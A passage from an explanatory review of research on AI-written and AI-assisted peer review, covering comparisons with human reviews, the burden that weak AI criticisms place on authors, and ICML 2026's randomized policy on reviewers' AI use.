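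*AI-assisted peer review* (Babker, 2026) describes a comparison with a similar result. Suleiman and colleagues took 720 comments by human reviewers on 20 medical articles and looked for each one in GPT-4's output. The output fully agreed with 6.7% of the comments, partly agreed with 12.8%, contradicted 2.1%, and contained nothing equivalent to the other 78.5%. Agreement was especially low on methods. These figures look worse than they are, because in the *Nature*-family study even a second human reviewer made only about a quarter of the first one's criticisms.

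### Two editors at a cardiology journal

Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found the opposite. They took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted after revision and half rejected, along with the 77 human reviews from the first round. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote 41 reviews (one manuscript got two) in deep research mode, in which a chatbot searches the web before answering. The prompt asked for a thorough review of methodology, data integrity, clinical relevance and manuscript quality, to the standards of a high-impact cardiology journal. Zancanaro and colleagues don't report the model versions or which model reviewed which manuscript.

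Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in a single format, removing bullet points, headings and stock openings typical of AI. Two experienced editors then scored the reviews from 0 to 2 on seven criteria without knowing who had written them. But the investigators knew which reviews came from AI and could have unintentionally improved some more than others.

| Criterion | AI | Human | P-value |
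|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the manuscript | 1.88 | 1.69 | 0.031 |
| Focus on its core content | 1.93 | 1.68 | 0.002 |
| Balance of strengths and weaknesses | 1.88 | 1.42 | <0.001 |
| Suggestions for improvement | 1.93 | 1.69 | 0.007 |
| Precision | 1.90 | 1.44 | <0.001 |
| Politeness | 1.76 | 1.66 | 0.30 |
| Clear recommendation | 1.93 | 1.78 | 0.043 |

The abstract reports that the AI reviews scored significantly higher on five criteria, but six of the differences meet the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Because they ran seven tests, they should arguably have used a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Four differences meet that threshold, one of them narrowly.

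The precision score comes closest to measuring accuracy. Zancanaro and colleagues define it as the specificity and accuracy of the critique, so a specific but false criticism could still score well. The researchers did not count false claims or say whether the editors read the manuscripts. The result is good evidence that editors find AI reviews clear and useful even when they don't know the source, but weak evidence that the criticisms were true.

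The study's main measure was agreement with the journal's final decision. The AI reviews agreed with it on 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), and the majority of human reviewers agreed with it on 23 of the 32 manuscripts that had a majority (71.9%). The sample is too small to show that the AI is "non-inferior", as Zancanaro and colleagues call it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 points worse than the human reviewers to 17 points better. The journal also saw the human reviews before deciding, which favors the humans. All 40 manuscripts have since been published, including the rejected ones, so a chatbot searching the web may have found the published versions, which could favor the AI.

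The AI reviewers in the cardiology study recommended only major revision (24 times) or rejection (17 times). Zancanaro and colleagues count major revision as a vote for publication, but Hamroun, whose four models reviewed articles from leading journals, counted it as a harsh verdict. By Hamroun's standard, the AI reviewers judged every manuscript harshly, including the 20 that the journal later published.

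### Authors rate the reviews of their own papers

Authors can tell when a reviewer has misread their paper without looking anything up. In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) surveyed authors who had submitted a preprint to Review Commons, a service that organizes peer review without deciding whether to publish. Each author received an AI review of their preprint from a commercial system called qed (version 1.0). The system breaks a paper into a tree of claims, marks gaps in the support for each claim, and suggests either more experiments or more modest wording.

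Lemberger and colleagues contacted 408 authors, and 109 rated both the human and AI reviews from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. The authors rated the human reviews higher for being critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based, and rated the two about equally for clarity and politeness. "Critical" meant accurately identifying the most relevant gaps, so that rating partly concerns accuracy. However, the researchers did not count misreadings, and they treat the ratings only as a sign of general trends.

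Authors compared one AI review with all the human reviews of their paper together, usually three. Three people would be expected to cover more than one AI reviewer does, so the survey can't show how qed compares with a single human. Authors also knew which reviews were human and which was AI. The researchers had interests on both sides, since Mastboim and Rechavi founded qed and Lemberger manages Review Commons, though the result went against the interests of qed's founders.

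One author found the AI review "much more to the point" than the human ones, while others worried that AI would make reviews more alike. When 98 authors voted on nine possible uses of AI reviews, the most popular was checking their own work before submission, followed by helping reviewers check their reports. Few wanted a journal that relied on AI reviews, even with an editor overseeing them. Authors can ignore a bad criticism much more easily when it comes from an AI they use privately than when a journal sends it.

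### What AI and human reviewers write about

Part of the disagreement could come from differences in content between AI and human reviews, if editors and authors value different things. In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 review machine learning papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They then counted the most common topical words in these reviews and in human ones.

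| Reviewer | Five most common topical words |
|---|---|
| Human | methods, results, performance, experiments, theoretical |
| GPT-4o | theoretical, datasets, experimental, reproducibility, empirical |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | theoretical, methods, significant, contributions, computational |
| DeepSeek-V3 | theoretical, empirical, results, experiments, methods |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models emphasize theory while human reviewers emphasize methods and experiments, but the word lists only partly support this. "Theoretical" ranks first for all three models and fifth for humans, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a lot about experiments. Only the human top 15 includes "baseline", the existing method that a new one has to beat, which suggests that human reviewers asked about specific comparisons more often. A word count also can't show whether a reviewer was praising a paper's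 theory or asking for more of it. The models are also old, and the scientists who graded newer ones in the *Nature*-family study praised their attention to statistics and methods more than anything else.

For 40 papers, Chen and colleagues also asked people with reviewing experience to choose among four reviews. A human wrote one, and AI wrote the other three, one from a plain prompt, one from a revised prompt that guided it through several stages of reflection, and one from the revised prompt plus human reviews of other papers as examples.

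| Review | Most constructive | Most specific | Most faithful to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| AI, plain prompt | 11.2% | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| AI, revised prompt | 28.5% | 45.2% | 27.5% |
| AI, revised prompt and examples | 12.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |

The revised prompt led these judges to rate AI reviews as more specific than human ones, but not as more faithful. Two further tests gave conflicting results on whether it made them more accurate. When Chen and colleagues checked ten claims from each AI review, 20.8% were unsupported with the plain prompt and 17.4% with the revised one. Adding typical words from human reviews to the revised prompt lowered the figure to 11.7%. On a separate measure of faithfulness, however, the revised prompt scored slightly lower than the plain one (0.52 compared with 0.56). A prompt that changed only the style scored highest, at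 0.77, but its reviews also referred to the paper's content least often, which gave them fewer chances to get it wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the negative results are due to older models. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4o and Gemini with human reviewers on 300 manuscripts submitted to three ophthalmology journals in 2023 and 2024. The models recommended rejecting 2% of the manuscripts, while the human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%. Such a lenient reviewer is of little use to an editor selecting papers. In the cardiology study, where the models had deep research tools that did not exist in mid-2024, 41% of AI reviews and 36% of human reviews recommended rejection.

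But the age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because an editor at *The BMJ* rated reviews by older models above human reviews. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports early results in which the editor rated 25 reviews by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and ten human reviews of the same five manuscripts. On a five-point scale, the AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the human reviews averaged 2.70. For comments on writing, organization, tables and figures, the averages were 3.72 and 1.80. These averages could change a lot with more data, since they come from one editor and five manuscripts.

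Who judges the reviews seems to matter more. Editors preferred the AI reviews in the cardiology study, at *The BMJ* and in the Harvard comparison, while the Review Commons authors preferred the human ones. One plausible reason is that editors value complete, well-organized reports, while authors notice whether the reviewer understood their work.

The AAAI-26 survey by Biswas and colleagues, however, showed that authors don't always prefer human reviews. Those authors compared a staged GPT-5 system with individual reviewers, while the Review Commons authors compared an early commercial product with three human reviews at once. The result can therefore depend on whether the AI is compared with one human review or several, as well as on the AI itself.

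Authors also have a motive to prefer a review that asks less of them. This probably doesn't explain the Review Commons result, because the AI reviews arrived after peer review and authors did not have to act on them, so such a bias would have favored the AI reviews. Li concedes that the bias is possible, but argues that authors object far more to a long review that misses the main scientific issues than to a demanding one.

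### The cost of answering weak criticisms

Journals normally require authors to answer every point in the reviews they receive. Li searched for studies of AI reviews with help from Claude and Gemini, found about 20, and concluded in October 2026 that none had tested AI reviews under this rule. Li is less worried about AI reviews that authors may ignore, as in the Review Commons experiment. AAAI-26 also did not require a point-by-point answer to the AI review, and authors in the cardiology study did not have to respond to the AI reviews at all.

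Li's objection matters because an error rate is a poor measure of how much work a review causes. In the *Nature*-family study, 26.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were true but minor or poorly supported, so a review with five criticisms would contain about 1.3 weak ones and 0.7 false ones. Human reviewers cause such work too. About 44% of the top-rated human's criticisms were true but weak, and human reviews were longer.

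With no limit on how many weaknesses it could list, Claude Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 per paper in Guo's test, and the paper's text contradicted about 1.4 of them. If the imaginary sleep trial's authors spent half an hour on each weakness, they would need 13.5 hours, of which only about 40 minutes would go to the contradicted points. In practice, the time per point would vary widely. They could answer a false complaint about a missing control group in one sentence, but if the reviewer asked them to repeat the trial at a second university, they would need months to do it or a careful argument to refuse. Some authors would probably run an unnecessary analysis because it seemed safer than arguing with a reviewer.

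Babker argues that authors bear almost all the burden of false alarms, and that those without statisticians or other research support are affected most. Authors often can't find out which model or prompt produced a criticism, and they can't ask the model to explain it. Babker also says that most current systems don't monitor false alarms or give authors a way to report them. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the burden. The two studies that Babker cites on the time authors spend refuting false criticisms tested how well AI performed a review task, and did not record authors' time.

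Li concludes that AI reviews are generally not better than human ones when authors or reviewers judge them, and would probably look worse if authors had to answer every point. The first claim is too strong, given the AAAI-26 survey. The second is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it. Li suggests that editors be allowed to discard a review they strongly suspect AI wrote in full, which would spare authors the work of answering it but could also remove valid criticisms.

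The full *BMJ* study will cover 200 submissions to four journals and survey authors about both kinds of review. It will not answer Li's question, because the AI reviews play no part in the journals' decisions. Babker proposes parallel trials of human, AI and mixed reviewing that would also track how authors revise their papers. To measure the burden on authors, researchers would have to require them to answer the AI's criticisms, record the hours they spent, and have an expert judge which of the resulting changes improved the paper.

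## ICML 2026: reviewers who use AI, and whether they check its output

Human reviewers often submit AI-written criticisms as their own, so authors have to answer them without knowing that an AI wrote them. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement, which could be as little as light editing (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). ICLR allowed AI help if reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for what it wrote. Unlike the official AI reviews at AAAI-26, each of these reviews had a human signatory who could have corrected its mistakes.

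The software probably did not mistake many purely human reviews for AI ones. When Pangram ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, it labeled none of them fully AI-generated. But that test doesn't measure how often the software gives this label to human-written reviews that AI only polished. Kim and colleagues, who studied AI use at ICML 2026, cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labeled polished human reviews as AI-written.

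Pangram's estimate also covers only who wrote the reviews, not how accurate they are. A reviewer who has a model write every sentence can still check each one against the paper and submit a review with no false claims, and a reviewer who uses no AI can still wrongly claim that the imaginary sleep trial has no control group. Emi relays the economist Alex Imas's argument that judging whether an AI review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. If so, reviewers who use AI to save time have a strong reason not to check its output.

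### A randomized policy

In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), the conference's chairs explain that they adopted two policies because researchers disagreed sharply about AI in peer review. The conservative policy banned AI. The permissive policy let reviewers use it to understand the paper and related work and to polish their text, but not to judge the paper, suggest criticisms or draft the review. ICML advised reviewers under the permissive policy to write down their assessment outside the chatbot first and to watch for hallucinations when polishing it.

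Even a permitted use of AI can put a false claim into a review. Suppose a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain the sleep trial's design, and the chatbot overlooks the control group. The reviewer may then write, without AI help and without breaking a rule, that the trial had no control group.

Kim and colleagues compared the policies in two ways. They randomly chose 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved them to the ban. They also took 1,920 reviewers who had no preference, randomly assigned each to one of the policies, and compared their reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one review from each group. The table's last column gives the average difference on those papers, with a plus sign where the permissive policy was higher. For quality, it covers only the 560 papers with rated reviews from both groups.

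| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Difference between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not compared |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Quality, rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The permissive policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Reviews written under it were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher in the comparison of papers, but the gain halved when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. The comparison of reviewers showed no gain, but its 95% interval (−0.11 to 0.10) is too wide to rule out one of the same size.

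The researchers randomized the policy, not the use of AI, and many reviewers ignored the policy. In a sample of reviews by randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram's software classified 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. By this measure, the policy changed AI use in only about 13% of reviews, so any effect of AI would appear only about one-eighth as large when the two groups are compared.

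The 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing by 0.128, the difference in AI use, gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.6. AI could therefore have moved the scores of the affected reviews by half a point on average without the experiment detecting it. The calculation is rough because the software makes mistakes. In a later survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used AI. A gap that large would narrow the range to about 0.1 in either direction, although many of those respondents had chosen their policy.

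Nobody counted the false claims in the reviews. Kim and colleagues warn that AI-assisted reviews may look better to area chairs without being more accurate. The chairs' rating scale could also have biased ratings against AI, since its lowest grade covers any review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated", whether or not its claims are true. A good test would have experts check each criticism in the reviews of the 940 papers that both groups reviewed, without knowing which policy each review was written under.

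### What reviewers said they used AI for

The anonymous survey received 1,486 responses in July 2026, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% had used AI anyway. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. The table shows how common some uses were among these 425.

| Use of AI | Permissive policy | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
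| Checking technical correctness | Not mentioned | 40.7% |
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not mentioned | 22.8% |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |

The most common of these is a gray area. A reviewer who asks AI whether a proof is correct gets a judgment about the paper, and that judgment may be wrong.

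The real rates of rule-breaking may well be higher. The survey was voluntary and excluded reviewers ICML had already caught breaking the ban. Reviewers with ICML's top award for good reviewing made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers, although correcting for this hardly changed the results. Pangram's software classified only about half of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. Some of the rest may have come from reviewers who used ordinary grammar checkers, which the ban allowed.

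Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or unclear rules. One described sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and a reviewer influenced in this way is no longer an independent check on the AI.

### How carefully they checked

Of the 656 reviewers who used AI and answered the question, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. Of the 654 who answered a separate question, 82.6% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews, and about half of those said they would also stand behind every minor detail.

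The remaining 17.4%, about 114 people, had doubts about at least some of the claims they had submitted. This doesn't show that AI caused the doubts, because only reviewers who had used AI were asked this question, leaving no figure for those who hadn't. Some people probably have doubts about criticisms they come up with themselves too.

The ICML reviewers may have checked AI output less thoroughly than they said. Careful checking takes time, but 76.3% of the AI users said AI had reduced the time they spent, and only 12.5% said it had increased it. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers using ChatGPT saved no time overall, because they spent the time they gained on verifying its output.

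But how hard it is to check AI output depends on the task. The most common use at ICML was polishing, which 73.8% of the AI users reported, and a reviewer can quickly compare a polished sentence with the original. Reviewers could name more than one use, and 66.5% reported using AI to understand the paper. To catch a misreading, they would have had to find the passage in the paper that the AI had got wrong or overlooked.

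These answers are self-reports, and Kim and colleagues did not observe how reviewers checked AI output. When asked how to use AI well, respondents recommended checking everything it produced, including rephrased sentences, against the manuscript before adding it to a review. Some who had avoided AI doubted that it was worth the trouble, and one area chair thought that verifying its work would take about as long as doing the work alone.

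Area chairs should provide a second check. Of the 160 who responded, 75 had used AI in their own work. Of the 72 who described how, 45.8% had used it to combine the views of different reviewers, and only 16.7% to understand papers. If a reviewer copies a false criticism from one chatbot and an area chair uses another to summarize the reviews, the criticism could reach the final recommendation without anyone comparing it with the paper. Kim and colleagues did not examine how often this happens.

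### Responsibility and penalties

Under both ICML policies, reviewers are responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they use, and "any hallucinated content" can lead to disciplinary action. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, people who break its rules may face sanctions or have their own submissions rejected, and ICML may give their names to other conferences and journals that ask.

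ICML announced penalties in March 2026 for breaking the ban on AI use, not for false claims in reviews. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the chairs report finding 795 AI-assisted reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without completing their review. These papers belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers, whom ICML had required to review because they had submitted papers.

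The chairs stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews, so a reviewer who broke the ban but checked every sentence could still have a paper rejected. They mention no penalty for a hallucinated claim under either policy. They also caught only a minority of those who broke the ban. About 10,900 reviewers worked under it, and the 506 caught are roughly 5% of them, far below the 22.5% who admitted using AI in the survey.

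Many survey respondents doubted that any conference could enforce limits on AI use, and proposed holding reviewers accountable for the quality of their reviews instead. ICLR took a step in this direction in 2026 by telling area chairs which reviews appeared to be entirely AI-generated and asking them to weigh this when flagging low-quality reviews. It did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI for the writing but made reasonable judgments.

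A newer rule, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, requires anyone who writes or edits a review with AI to submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the AI. ICLR can reject all of a reviewer's papers over falsehoods from AI. A chair could use the original assessment and the exchanges to see whether a criticism came from the reviewer or appeared only after the AI became involved. But to find out whether the criticism is true, the chair would still have to read the paper or use an automatic claim checker, and these checkers raise many false alarms.

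### Higher scores in AI-assisted reviews

Earlier studies compared the scores in AI-assisted and human reviews, which gives some indirect evidence of whether reviewers correct an AI's judgment. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. These reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale than human reviews of the same papers. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

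The researchers then matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews and the same scores from all but one reviewer. Among borderline papers, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

However, reviewers had chosen whether to use AI. If lenient or hurried reviewers were more likely to use it, their scores might have been higher anyway. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. The ICML experiment avoids this problem and found no effect on scores, but both results can be right because the experiment tested a policy under which reviewers were not supposed to let AI judge the paper.

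Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared reviews people wrote with and without AI help to reviews written entirely by a model. The model rated ICLR 2025 papers much higher than people did, especially weak papers, and would have accepted some of them that people would have rejected. Reviewers with AI help separated strong papers from weak ones better than the model did, but less well than reviewers without AI help.

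Sharma and colleagues conclude that human involvement partly corrects the model's leniency. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise even if no one corrected the model. If half of the AI-assisted reviewers only polished their own text and the other half copied the model's verdict, their average would also fall between the human reviewers' and the model's. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 favored far fewer papers than human reviewers did in Guo's test, so a reviewer who defers to a newer model might now be too harsh.

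### AI that comments on human reviews

At ICLR 2025, reviewers wrote their reviews first, and AI then commented on them without changing them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system on Claude Sonnet 3.5 that read each review with the paper and looked for vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model proposed comments. Later steps merged them, removed inaccurate or nitpicking ones, and tested the rest before the reviewer saw them.

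The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for this feedback, and 18,946 received it. The reviewers revised 26.6% of those reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. They adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, fewer than one in five of those they received. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 cases. Those cases came from reviews where the reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe a typical review.

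This feedback can correct a reviewer's misreading. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI feedback noted that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. But such comments were rare, because the system had to be certain of a mistake and quote the passage that proved it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI feedback makes reviews clearer and more specific, but not that it makes them more accurate.

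Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. They found no significant sign that the feedback made reviewers feel less accountable for their reviews. But 56.9% of the respondents said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the experiment, so the sample was probably more receptive than most reviewers.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes. Some respondents called the suggestions redundant or limited to wording, and one said the AI had missed a recommendation already in the review. These reviewers could ignore a bad suggestion with little consequence, because neither the authors nor the area chair ever saw it.
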